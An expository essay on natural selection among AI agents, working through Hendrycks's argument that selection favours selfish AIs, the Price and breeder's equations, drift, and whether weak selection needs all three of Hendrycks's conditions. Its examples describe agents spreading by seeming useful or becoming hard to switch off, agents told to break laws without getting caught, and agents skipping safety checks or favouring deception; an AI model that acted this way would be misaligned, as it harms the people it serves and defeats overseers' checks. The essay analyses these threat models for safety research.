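# Natural selection among AI agents and the conditions under which it is weak

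## What is natural selection among AI agents, and why might an analysis leave it out?

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population when variants with certain traits spread more than others and pass those traits on. Biologists developed the idea for living things, but selection can happen without genes or anyone's intention. An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. People copy, imitate, buy and discard agents, so some kinds become common and others disappear.

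Suppose a hundred companies each run a customer-service agent, with fifty using agent A and fifty using agent B. Both agents are polite, and both passed the same tests before release. A ends conversations a little sooner, which makes it cheaper to run, so the ratio of companies using A to companies using B grows by 10% each month. After one year 76 of the hundred companies use A, and after two years 91 do. The average agent has become more curt because companies copied A more than B, even though no developer intended this and no individual agent changed.

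Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced something close to natural selection among AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. By the last round, the descendants of a single founding agent made up 93% of the population on average over ten runs, compared with 32% in a control version where agents were removed and copied at random. Accuracy in the market fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts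 that forbade any written working became dominant. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so none of them can have planned this. However, the researchers built the copying rule into the market, and a real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when such a process occurs. He reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and these differences in fitness pass from parents to offspring. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates them for AI as variation (individuals differ in their traits), retention (later versions tend to resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (different variants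 propagate at different rates). The customer-service agents meet all three conditions, since they differ in curtness, a copy of A is as curt as the original, and A spreads faster.

Lewontin's principles apply to any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural transmission, and do not require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other.

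Fitness here means only the rate at which something spreads. A table in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) pairs reproductive fitness in biology with performance in AI systems. The match holds only to the extent that better performance leads to more copies, which it may not. Hendrycks points out that an agent can also spread by merely appearing useful, or by being so embedded in a company's operations that nobody wants to switch it off.

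In an appendix Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, adapted from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a population with discrete generations, a trait Z evolves by natural selection if:

1. Z varies.
2. Z covaries with the quantity of information that individuals leave behind, and it does so partly because Z itself makes a difference.
3. The variation can be retained, and retained without developmental bias.

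*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) uses "number of offspring" where Hendrycks uses information. The causal clause in the second condition rules out two cases that resemble selection for a trait. Curt agents might become common by luck, or because the maker of agent A, which is curt, also offers a discount that causes the agent to spread. In both cases the population becomes more curt without any selection for curtness.

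The third condition excludes change caused by copying. Pilgrim and colleagues had to deal with this kind of change. In their control version, which had no selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a model asked to reword a prompt tends to make it more thorough. Accuracy therefore collapsed in the market despite any such bias from rewording.

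Godfrey-Smith offers this list as an idealised recipe that is sufficient for selection, and does not claim that every real case fits it. The variation does not have to be random. Selection can also act on changes that someone intended as improvements, though Godfrey-Smith grants that it may then explain less of the result. This matters for AI because most new variants come from engineers who are trying to make something better.

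### What spreads, and what counts as a generation

In the customer-service example companies copied whole agents, but in practice people can also copy something smaller or larger. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on identity in AI systems, lists several things "an AI" may refer to, including a set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a model together with its prompts, memory and tools, and a lineage of related models such as successive versions of Claude. Weights spread when a developer serves them to more customers or when people download them. A prompt can spread while the weights stay fixed, as it did in the arithmetic market. A lineage grows as customers switch to it from rival developers' models.

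A developer's training practice can also spread when other laboratories adopt its architectures, datasets and training environments. Hendrycks counts this as retention even when the new model is trained from scratch. A training practice is not a typical individual, but Prieto, in *Individuality and Selection Redux*, disputes the assumption that a unit of selection must be an individual. Godfrey-Smith's account requires only that "parents" and "offspring" resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do.

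Philosophers of biology also distinguish the thing that gets copied from the thing that interacts with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* calls the second an "interactor", an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some things to be copied more than others. A customer interacts with an agent's model, prompt, memory and tools together, but a company that likes the result may copy only the prompt. An assessment of the model alone would miss this kind of spread. For a similar reason, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to examine the agentic system around the model.

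Selection on different units can also favour opposite traits. Lewontin's best example is the myxoma virus, which Australia introduced to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a single rabbit, a strain gained nothing by being mild. But mosquitoes carry the virus only from live rabbits, so a strain could no longer spread once it had killed its host, and over the years the virus grew less deadly. Similarly, a prompt that makes agents curt might spread inside a company because it cuts costs, but lose the company customers. Selection among prompts would then favour curtness, while selection among companies would work against it.

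The choice of unit determines what counts as a generation, which may be one round of copying, retraining, replacement or imitation. Lewontin observed that the force of selection at any level depends on how long a cycle takes at that level. A developer may take months to replace a set of weights, while an automated system can rewrite a prompt in minutes. In the earlier example, agent A's advantage of 10% per round would give it 52% of the companies after a year with one round, 76% with monthly rounds and more than 99% with weekly rounds. An analyst who counts model releases and another who counts prompt revisions can reach opposite conclusions about how fast the same agents are evolving.

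*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a model in which selection can take many human generations if the fittest type of AI is rare at first or has only a small advantage, though the delay shortens as more AI generations fit into one human generation. If type A started as one agent in a thousand, with the same 10% advantage, it would need about 72 rounds to reach half the population, which would take six years at one round a month or a little over an hour at one round a minute.

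Real AI agents are not all replaced at the same time, and for such populations Godfrey-Smith treats the "generation" as a convenient fiction. He imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one type every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. Yet the first type doubles each day, while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 per day. Because companies replace agents at irregular times, it is safer to measure how much each type of agent spreads per month or per year.

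### Hendrycks's argument

Writers have applied Darwin's ideas to machines since at least 1863, when Samuel Butler predicted in a newspaper essay, *Darwin among the Machines*, that machines would succeed humans as the dominant form of life. Hendrycks, writing for the research organisation Center for AI Safety, gave the idea its best-known modern form.

1. Companies, governments and individuals will use many AI agents and adapt them to different purposes, so agents will vary.
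2. Developers will make new agents by copying, modifying or learning from old ones, so traits will persist.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Given the first two points, natural selection will occur.
4. Competition between companies and between states will push people to hand decisions to AI and to drop checks on it. Selection may then become a dominant force in AI development and dampen the effect of safety measures.
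5. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others, with or without any selfish intent.
6. The most influential agents of the future are therefore likely to be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

The first three steps are hard to deny because almost any difference and any resemblance will satisfy them, but for the same reason they establish little. If agent A's monthly advantage were 0.1% instead of 10%, all three of Lewontin's conditions would still hold, yet after a year A would have 50.3% of the companies. The argument depends mainly on the fourth step, which concerns the strength of selection, and the fifth, which other writers contest.

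Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is the issue, and describes the risk as "a question of degree". According to the appendix, anyone who calls natural selection negligible and wants to consider only developers' choices must argue either that selection will not occur or that it will be weak. To argue that it will be weak, they must show that agents will adapt slowly, that few distinct kinds of agent will exist, and that competition will be mild.

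In the paper's conclusion, Hendrycks writes that evolutionary pressure will be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is intense. If any one of these is enough to make selection strong, then selection is weak only when all three are absent, which would explain the demand for all three conditions. But it is doubtful that any one is enough. Lewontin, following the statistician Ronald Fisher, held that variation in fitness limits the rate of evolution. Selection cannot act on a population of identical agents, no matter how quickly they adapt or how fiercely their owners compete.

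### Why many accounts consider one system and its makers

A design-only analysis describes future AI behaviour by considering what developers choose to build, leaving out selection among the resulting agents. Much of the literature on AI risk takes this approach. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that most safety work concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. They give two reasons: groups of interacting advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and nobody has yet solved the simpler problem of making even one advanced system safe.

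A third reason an analysis might leave out natural selection is that it assumes a single AI. Hendrycks contrasts the evolutionary view with a cluster of beliefs in which the only AI that matters is the one in the leading laboratory's server room. Selection then has no population to act on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips also assumes a single system. Hendrycks replies that such an AI would fare badly among rivals without so senseless an obsession. Few writers hold every belief in the cluster, but the single system is a common starting point.

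The simplification has advantages. With one system, a researcher can ask what its training rewarded, test how it behaves and trace a fault to someone's decision. There is also a developer to hold responsible and a chance to intervene before release. Analyzing a population requires knowing which agents people copy, how often and why, which is hard to find out. If most agents run on a handful of models, as Hammond and colleagues expect, studying one model also reveals a good deal about many agents.

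There are also reasons to think the omission has mattered little so far. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will, at least at first, decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. *The Artificial Self* describes the selection pressure on AI systems' raw ability to persist and spread as "currently comparatively weak", though it expects the effect to compound. In *Evolvable AI*, however, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say they think debates on AI safety have underrated the possibility of evolving AI. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected that they overstate how near a dangerous Darwinian regime is, and in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026)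 they appeal to the precautionary principle.

An analysis that considers only how agents are designed leaves out how common each kind of agent will be. Tests before release could have shown that agents A and B were both acceptable and that A was slightly more curt, but not that nine in ten companies would be using A two years later.

### Selection pressures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*

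Hammond and colleagues include selection as one of seven factors that can make groups of AI agents dangerous. They define selection pressures broadly, as forces that shape how a system evolves by influencing how it adapts to its environment. On this definition, the most prominent pressure on today's most powerful systems is gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in many small steps that reduce its error on a training objective. Selection in this broad sense therefore already occurs within the developer's design process.

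The report nevertheless likens gradient descent on a single agent to the growth of one organism, and evolution to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban. The comparison is apt because gradient descent alters one set of weights and need not involve a population in which some variants leave more copies than others. It is therefore a form of adaptation, but not natural selection under Lewontin's conditions. An analysis of design alone can account fully for training and still miss what happens among the finished agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote that this later stage, in which developers and users discard and replace agents according to how they perform after release, "could become more relevant in future".

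Training or selecting agents on how well they do relative to others might favour dispositions such as aggression or deception, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. Models may also pick up vengefulness and similar tendencies from human data. Agents that keep exploiting one another's weaknesses may develop capabilities that nobody asked for.

In the report's main experimental example, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a repeated game of giving over several generations, with new agents learning from the more successful half of the previous generation. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90% in Claude populations, but began near 70% and declined in GPT-4 populations. These results suggest that the same selection rule can have different effects on different models, but they do not isolate the effect of selection. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, the experiment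 had no control without selection, so part of the change may come from how each model rewrites the strategies it inherits.

Hammond and colleagues note in a footnote that selection pressures differ from competitive pressures, which can exist even where agents cannot adapt. Two trading programs with fixed code may compete fiercely for years without either changing. Lewontin's bacteria, by contrast, undergo selection without competing for resources. The amount of competition among AI agents therefore does not reliably indicate how strong selection is, although competition is one of the three things Hendrycks asks a sceptic to rule out.

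## How strong is selection, and must all three conditions hold for it to be weak?

Competition is an unreliable guide to the strength of selection. To measure selection, biologists usually start from an equation that George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else.

### The Price equation

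Let z stand for a trait, such as the average length in seconds of an agent's conversations. Let w stand for an agent's fitness, measured as the factor by which its share of the population grows or shrinks in one generation, so that the average w is always 1. Let Δz be the difference between an agent and its own successors. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

E is the average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to spread faster and negative if they tend to spread more slowly. Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* (2020) calls Cov(w, z) the selection term and E(wΔz) the transmission term.

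The derivation starts with an agent that has a share q of the population and a trait value z. Its successors have a share qw and a trait value z + Δz. The new average trait value is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all agents, and the old average is the sum of qz. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Because the average w is 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

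Suppose that, among the hundred companies with customer-service agents, A's conversations last 240 seconds and B's last 300. Each agent starts with half the market, so the average is 270 seconds. In the first month A's share rises to 52.4%, which lowers the average by 1.4 seconds (the selection term). If an update also lengthens every conversation by two seconds that month, the transmission term is +2 and the average rises by 0.6 seconds instead. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the agents were becoming more patient, even though selection was favouring the curter agent.

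Price also showed that the selection term is itself a product:

Cov(w, z) = (slope of fitness on the trait) × (variance of the trait)

The slope is taken from the straight line that best fits a plot of fitness against the trait. In the example, each extra second of conversation lowers fitness by about 0.0016 and the variance is 900, so the slope times the variance is about −1.4. If either is zero, selection does not change the trait. Gardner stresses that this calculation does not assume a straight-line relationship. The product gives the exact effect of selection even where the line fits badly.

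The variance shrinks as selection proceeds. After two years, when A has 91% of the market, the variance has fallen from 900 to about 300, and the average conversation shortens by only half a second a month. A's monthly advantage is still 10%, but few companies are left to switch to it.

The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it cannot predict anything. Critics have compared it to the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is useful because it gives a fully general definition of selection. For AI agents, it shows which quantities a forecaster would have to estimate.

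### Fisher's theorem and the breeder's equation

Two older results follow from Price's equation, as *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* notes. One is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. It covers the case where the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation, so that offspring have the same fitness as their parents. If f is the factor by which each type multiplies per generation, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives the result as:

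rise in average f = (variance of f) / (average f)

If A multiplies by 1.1 each month and B by 1.0, the average f rises from 1.05 to about 1.052 in the first month. Variance is never negative, so average fitness can only rise until the fittest of the original types makes up the whole population. Higher average fitness may still be bad for customers.

The guarantee no longer holds once mutation is appreciable. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* illustrates this with what biologists call the survival of the flattest. A type with very high fitness can lose to one with lower fitness if most small changes ruin the first and leave the second almost unharmed. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this prediction. A prompt that works only in its exact wording would have the same disadvantage if people reworded it whenever they copied it. AIs that design very different successors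 would fit the conditions of Fisher's theorem even less well.

The other result is the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to plan their programmes. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, write it as:

gain per year = (σ × i × r) / L

Here σ is the standard deviation of heritable differences in the population, i is the selection intensity (how extreme the chosen parents are), r is the accuracy with which the breeder identifies the best candidates, and L is the number of years in a breeding cycle. The original equation gave the gain per cycle, and Eberhart later added L to express it as change over time.

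In quantitative genetics, selection intensity (i) is the standardised selection differential. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* defines it as the difference between the means of the selected group and the whole population, measured in standard deviations. For a normally distributed trait, keeping the best half gives an i of 0.8, and keeping the best 5% gives about 2.06.

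Suppose a company tests many versions of a prompt to shorten conversations. The heritable differences between versions have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the tests have an accuracy of 0.5, and the company keeps the best 5%. Each cycle then shortens the average conversation by about 10 seconds. If the company runs a cycle every month instead of once a year, the yearly change grows from about 10 seconds to about two minutes, provided that each round of rewriting restores the variation.

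Testing more candidates helps little. The best of ten candidates lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand lies 3.2 above it, so testing a hundred times as many only about doubles i. Going from yearly to daily cycles, by contrast, multiplies the yearly change by 365. Cobb and colleagues likewise consider shorter breeding cycles the most promising way to speed up progress in crops without much larger programmes. The yearly change can be small even when breeders select deliberately. Cobb and colleagues report that the few reliable estimates for public breeding programmes in developing countries show gains of well under 1% a year under the conditions most smallholder farmers face.

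### What "intensity" can refer to

People who call selection intense may mean any of three things. The first is how strongly fitness depends on the trait, which is the slope in Price's equation. The second is how much the trait changes per generation, which also depends on the amount of heritable variation. The third is how much it changes per year, which depends on the number of generations per year as well.

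Fitness can depend strongly on a trait even when selection changes that trait little or not at all. In a market that charges agents for every word, fitness depends heavily on the length of answers, but if all the agents write equally long answers, the change per generation is zero. If the answers differ in length but customers choose an agent once and never reconsider, the change per generation could be large and the change per year close to zero.

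How much a trait affects fitness depends on the environment as well as the agent. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutants to originals doubles roughly every four minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so resistance gave no advantage. Similarly, curtness may help an agent spread where companies pay by the minute but not where they pay a flat fee.

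A trait can also spread because it accompanies another trait that selection favors. *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* distinguishes selection gradients, which measure a trait's direct effect on fitness after removing the effects of correlated traits included in the analysis, from selection differentials, which measure the trait's total association with fitness. Suppose that agents that skip safety checks also answer faster, and that customers care only about speed. Skipping checks then has a gradient of zero and a positive differential. We would use the differential to predict how common the habit will become and the gradient to work out how to stop it.

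In the wild, selection differentials are usually small. *The strength and form of natural selection on transcript abundance* estimated them for 18,717 gene transcripts, whose abundance shows how active each gene is, and found a median size of 0.047 standard deviations. Keeping the best 5% of candidates gives a differential more than forty times as large. Even so, if offspring fully inherited a shift of 0.047 standard deviations each generation, a trait would move by one standard deviation in about 21 generations.

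### Selection intensity in game theory

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others are doing, and there "intensity of selection" means something else. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, use a model in which two individuals, drawn at random, compare payoffs. One then copies the other's strategy with a probability of:

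1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

The payoff difference is the other's payoff minus one's own, and β is the intensity of selection. If β is 0, payoffs have no influence and the probability of copying is always one half. For a payoff difference of 1, the chance of copying the better strategy is 52.5% when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and more than 99.9% when β is 10. As long as β is finite, people sometimes copy a worse strategy. In the limit of very large β, they always copy the better one, so only the order of the payoffs matters, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. A strategy that saves one cent would then spread as reliably as one that saves a thousand dollars.

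A value of β can be interpreted only if the units of the payoffs are known. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that multiplying all payoffs by some number has the same effect as multiplying β by it. A β of 0.1 for payoffs in dollars is therefore the same as a β of 0.001 for payoffs in cents. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) relies on this equivalence when it compares language models playing for different stakes with a simulated population of 100 imitators, in which raising the stakes is the same as strengthening selection.

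"Weak selection" is a technical term here too, often meaning that β is far below 1. The chance of copying is then close to ½ + β × (payoff difference)/4. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) uses a stricter condition for one such process, that β multiplied by the number of individuals is far below 1, so a β of 0.01 counts as weak among five agents but not among a thousand.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the copying rule to model 512 people who each choose one of three language models and tell it to act either selfishly or for the group. The resulting strategies played games in which individual and collective interests conflict, and each person then compared results with one randomly chosen peer. They set β to 1, which they call moderate selection, and scaled payoffs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap in payoffs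 gave a 73% chance of copying and a gap of 0.1 gave only 52.5%.

After 2,000 generations of these slight biases, group-minded users made up 9% to 19% of the population in games with 64 players, depending on the game. Random switching alone would have kept them at about half on average. In games with four players, they made up 18% to 56%. The exact results were sensitive to β, but larger groups remained more prone to bad outcomes. The model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, which would probably make real users less responsive to payoffs.

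A breeder can measure i after choosing the parents, whereas a game theorist sets β before the simulation begins. Neither measures how fast the population changes. If every agent earns the same payoff, the population will change only by chance, however high β is.

### How long a takeover takes

Population geneticists usually express a type's advantage as a selection coefficient, s. If s is 0.01, the type spreads 1% faster per generation than its rival, so the ratio between their numbers grows by 1% each generation. To go from 1% of the population to 99%, a type must raise that ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, an increase by a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, so the number of generations is:

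9.19 / ln(1 + s)

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | Time with quarterly generations | Time with daily generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 2,299 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 924 | 231 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 96 | 24 years | 3 months |
| 100% | 13 | 3.3 years | 13 days |

With the same 1% advantage, a takeover can last centuries or only a few years, depending on the length of a generation. Much of it is also hard to notice. A type with that advantage needs 241 generations to grow from 1% to 10% of the population, and during that time an observer might reasonably dismiss it as a niche product.

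Advantages can be far larger than 1%. In Lewontin's example of evening primroses, pollen carrying one version of a gene is 2.7 times as successful at fertilisation as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed this, the inferior version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

The formula assumes that s stays constant, which is doubtful over 231 years and may be doubtful over 2.5. Prices change, and a better model may replace both competing models before either displaces the other. The trait then keeps spreading only if the new model inherits it.

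Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than absolute time, and imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At a thousand generations an hour, a variant with a 1% advantage would take over the population in 55 minutes. However, a modification counts as a generation of selection only if it has time to affect how fast the agent spreads. If an agent rewrites itself a thousand times an hour but companies compare agents once a quarter, the companies' choices produce only four rounds of selection a year. Selection could be much faster inside an automated system that tests each rewrite and discards the worse ones.

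### Chance in small populations

Under the Price equation as it stands, luck counts as selection. If A spreads one month because a few managers' coin flips favoured it, the covariance between curtness and fitness that month is still positive. Gardner removes the effect of chance by using agents' expected fitness instead of the fitness they achieve. The rest of the change is drift, the random change in a population's make-up, which matters most when there are few agents.

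The standard model of drift and selection together is the Moran process. A population has a fixed number of members, N. At each step one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member chosen at random. If no new variants arise, one type eventually takes over the whole population. With equal fitness, each of the N members is equally likely to be the ancestor of everyone at the end, so a single new variant takes over with probability 1/N. *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) sets out the case in which the variant's relative fitness is r, where r is 1 + s. At every step the variant is then r times as likely to gain a member as to lose one, and its chance of taking over is:

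(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

| Number of agents | No advantage | 1% advantage | 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20.4% | 24% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

As a rough rule, selection outweighs drift when N × s, the number of agents times the variant's advantage, is well above 1. With five agents and a 1% advantage, N × s is 0.05, and the advantage makes almost no difference to which variant wins. With a thousand agents it is 10, and the variant is about ten times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage.

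The table also shows that a slightly better variant usually dies out. Even among a thousand agents, 99 in 100 variants with a 1% advantage disappear, most of them while still rare. Selection has more effect in a large population partly because more new variants arise there. If each agent is equally likely to produce one, a thousand agents produce 200 times as many as five.

Traulsen and colleagues show that the same formula applies to their copying rule if the payoff difference is constant, with r equal to exp(β × payoff difference). In the near coin toss from the simulation by Willis and colleagues, β is 1 and the payoff gap is 0.1. In a population of 512 without mutation, a single user's set-up would have a 9.5% chance of taking over with that lead, compared with 0.2% with no lead. Selection can therefore be hard to notice in any single decision and still dominate chance in the population.

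Experiments with language models often use much smaller populations. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) ran a Moran process with agents whose prompts made them aggressive, cooperative or neutral. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) did the same with populations of twelve, some starting with four agents of each kind and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other kinds. Under pure drift, where no kind has an advantage, a group's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so eight aggressive agents would have a two-thirds chance. If they started with four, a 1% advantage would raise their chance only from 33% to 35%, and a 10% advantage would raise it to 47%.

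Drift can change a population even without selection. In the control version of the arithmetic market, one founder's descendants multiplied by chance alone. Drift also removes variation, leaving less for selection to act on later. Plant breeders track this with the effective population size, which can be much smaller than the number of individuals. Cobb and colleagues warn that the smaller the effective size, the sooner a population becomes inbred and stops responding to selection.

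The distinction matters for AI because one decision can apply to many agents. If five companies each choose a model for a million agents, the agents do not spread or disappear independently, and the choice among models behaves more like a population of five than one of five million. One executive's preference could then outweigh a 1% difference in performance. The prompts that individual users write for those agents could still form a population of millions.

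### Testing the three conditions

Hendrycks asks anyone who calls selection weak to show slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition. Neither Hendrycks nor the biologists cited above test this requirement against the equations, so the test that follows is an inference from their work. Price's product and the breeder's division by time together suggest a rough formula:

change per year ≈ heritable variation × dependence of fitness on the trait × generations per year

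This product leaves out drift and the transmission term, and it applies only over periods short enough for the three factors to stay roughly constant. One factor close to zero is enough to keep the product close to zero. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem for the claim that the rate of adaptation is directly proportional to variation, which also implies that adaptation is slow when variation is close to zero.

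Selection among agents can be weak without all three of Hendrycks's conditions. Suppose a thousand trading firms all run the same agent with the same prompt, and each week the hundred least profitable firms close and a hundred new ones open with the same agent. Competition is fierce and generations are short, but after a year the agents are the same as at the start. Selection may have changed the firms, for example by favouring those with larger cash reserves, but it cannot change the agents until some firm edits its prompt.

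None of the three conditions is enough on its own to make selection weak. Suppose a market contains only two kinds of agent, each with half the customers, and one spreads twice as fast as the other per quarter. After a year it has 94% of the market. Selection is very strong here even though there are only two kinds of agent, but it is also short-lived, because little variation is left once the better agent has taken over most of the market. A thousand kinds of agent that all spread at the same rate would undergo no selection. The strength of selection depends on how much the agents differ in ways that affect their spread, and the number of kinds is a poor measure of that.

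Small differences in fitness do not guarantee weak selection either. If a type has an advantage of 0.1% per generation and starts with half the population, its share after a year is 50.1% with quarterly generations and 99.98% with hourly ones.

Of the three conditions, little competition does the least to weaken selection. Suppose two agents each start with a thousand users in a market with plenty of new customers. One grows by 20% a month and the other by 10%, and neither takes users from the other. After a year the faster one has 74% of all users. This is Lewontin's case of bacteria in excess broth, with customers in place of nutrients. A lack of competition would weaken selection only if it also removed the differences in growth. Even fierce competition may not affect selection on a particular trait. For example, if customers choose purely on price, and honest and dishonest agents cost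 the same, there is no selection for or against honesty.

The requirement also omits retention. If people rewrote an agent so thoroughly each time they copied it that successors resembled their parents no more than they resembled unrelated agents, selection would have no lasting effect, even with fast generations, great variety and intense competition. The breeder's equation includes this factor as heritability. Exact copying of model weights makes heritability very high, while loose imitation of another company's agent could make it low.

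Another problem with using speed of adaptation as a condition is that agents can change quickly with or without selection. If selection is causing the change, the speed is partly a result of the selection it is supposed to measure. Agents can also change because developers retrain them, which belongs in the transmission term. A developer that retrained all its agents to the same specification every month would be adapting them quickly while erasing the differences that selection requires.

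Selection can also be weak when several factors are moderately low, even if none is near zero. Hendrycks's list obscures this option for the sceptic. For example, if variation, the dependence of fitness on the trait and the number of generations per year are each a tenth of their values in a reference case, the yearly change is a thousandth as large.

### The case for demanding all three

The best defence of Hendrycks's requirement is that the factors do not vary independently. Competition gives companies a reason to release new versions sooner, tailor agents to particular customers and copy whatever works for their rivals. Hendrycks also argues that a varied group of agents copes better with change and makes more accurate decisions than a uniform one, which would give their owners another reason to vary them. Faster copying also gives new variants more opportunities to arise. If a rise in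 competition doubled all three factors in the formula, the change per year would be eight times as large.

On this reading, the requirement that all three conditions hold is about predicting whether selection will stay weak. A population of identical agents may be free of selection today, but if their owners compete hard, someone will soon try a variation. Anyone who argues that selection will stay weak because the agents vary little must then explain why competition won't create more variety, which comes close to arguing that all three conditions hold.

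The defence is plausible, though competition can also reduce variety. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, intense competition between web browsers ended with Microsoft giving up Internet Explorer and building its successor, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Imitating a winner spreads its traits but also reduces variation, as in Fisher's theorem. Something other than competition, such as a rule that every new version must pass a six-month review, can also keep one factor low. Whether the three conditions rise together is therefore an empirical question that the equations cannot settle.

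It is reasonable to ask anyone who relies on a single factor to show that it is very low and will stay low for the whole period in question. With two types of agent, if the advantage per generation multiplied by the number of generations is below 0.1, a type that starts with half the population will end with no more than about 52.5%. A 1% advantage reaches that limit in ten generations, which take two and a half years if companies replace their agents every quarter and ten days if they replace them daily.

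## When developers choose which AI agents spread, is that still natural selection?

Price's equation has no term for who does the selecting. If agent A spreads because it is curt, the covariance between curtness and fitness is the same whether managers choose A after careful study or a script copies it automatically. A developer who keeps one agent and discards another is taking part in natural selection by Lewontin's conditions, and the main writers on the subject accept this. They disagree about what follows from it. Selection produced both wolves and lapdogs, so we cannot tell from the fact that selection occurs what kind of agent it will favour, or how far a developer's intentions will shape the result.

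### Choosing under competition

Hendrycks leaves the distinction between deliberate and natural selection out of the main argument because, the appendix explains, the people who formally control AI development often have little choice. A company that has to keep up with its rivals will keep whichever agent helps it do so, which makes most deliberate selection "a function of competition, not a function of what improves safety the most". When people select an agent for its competitiveness, the market is selecting it through them. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

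In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies might tell their agents not to break the law, while a few tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent told not to get caught may rarely break the law, but it has more options and will tend to outperform the others. Managers who prefer the stricter instruction may have to drop it once they start losing customers to companies that use the looser one.

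Hendrycks adds that a developer who resists this pressure has limited influence, because others can still build the more competitive agent. Once companies depend on an agent, it may also be too late to select against its traits, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and replace it with a more secure design.

The argument's main strength is that it works even if every developer is careful and well-meaning. But it assumes that competition leaves developers little choice. How much choice they have is an empirical question, and it probably varies between companies and between decisions.

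Hendrycks also cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". That is fair when asking whether selection is occurring, but the distinction between artificial and natural selection may still matter for predicting what selection will produce.

### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusions follow. They point out that the conditions are minimal, so a process can satisfy them and have little else in common with the evolution of wild animals.

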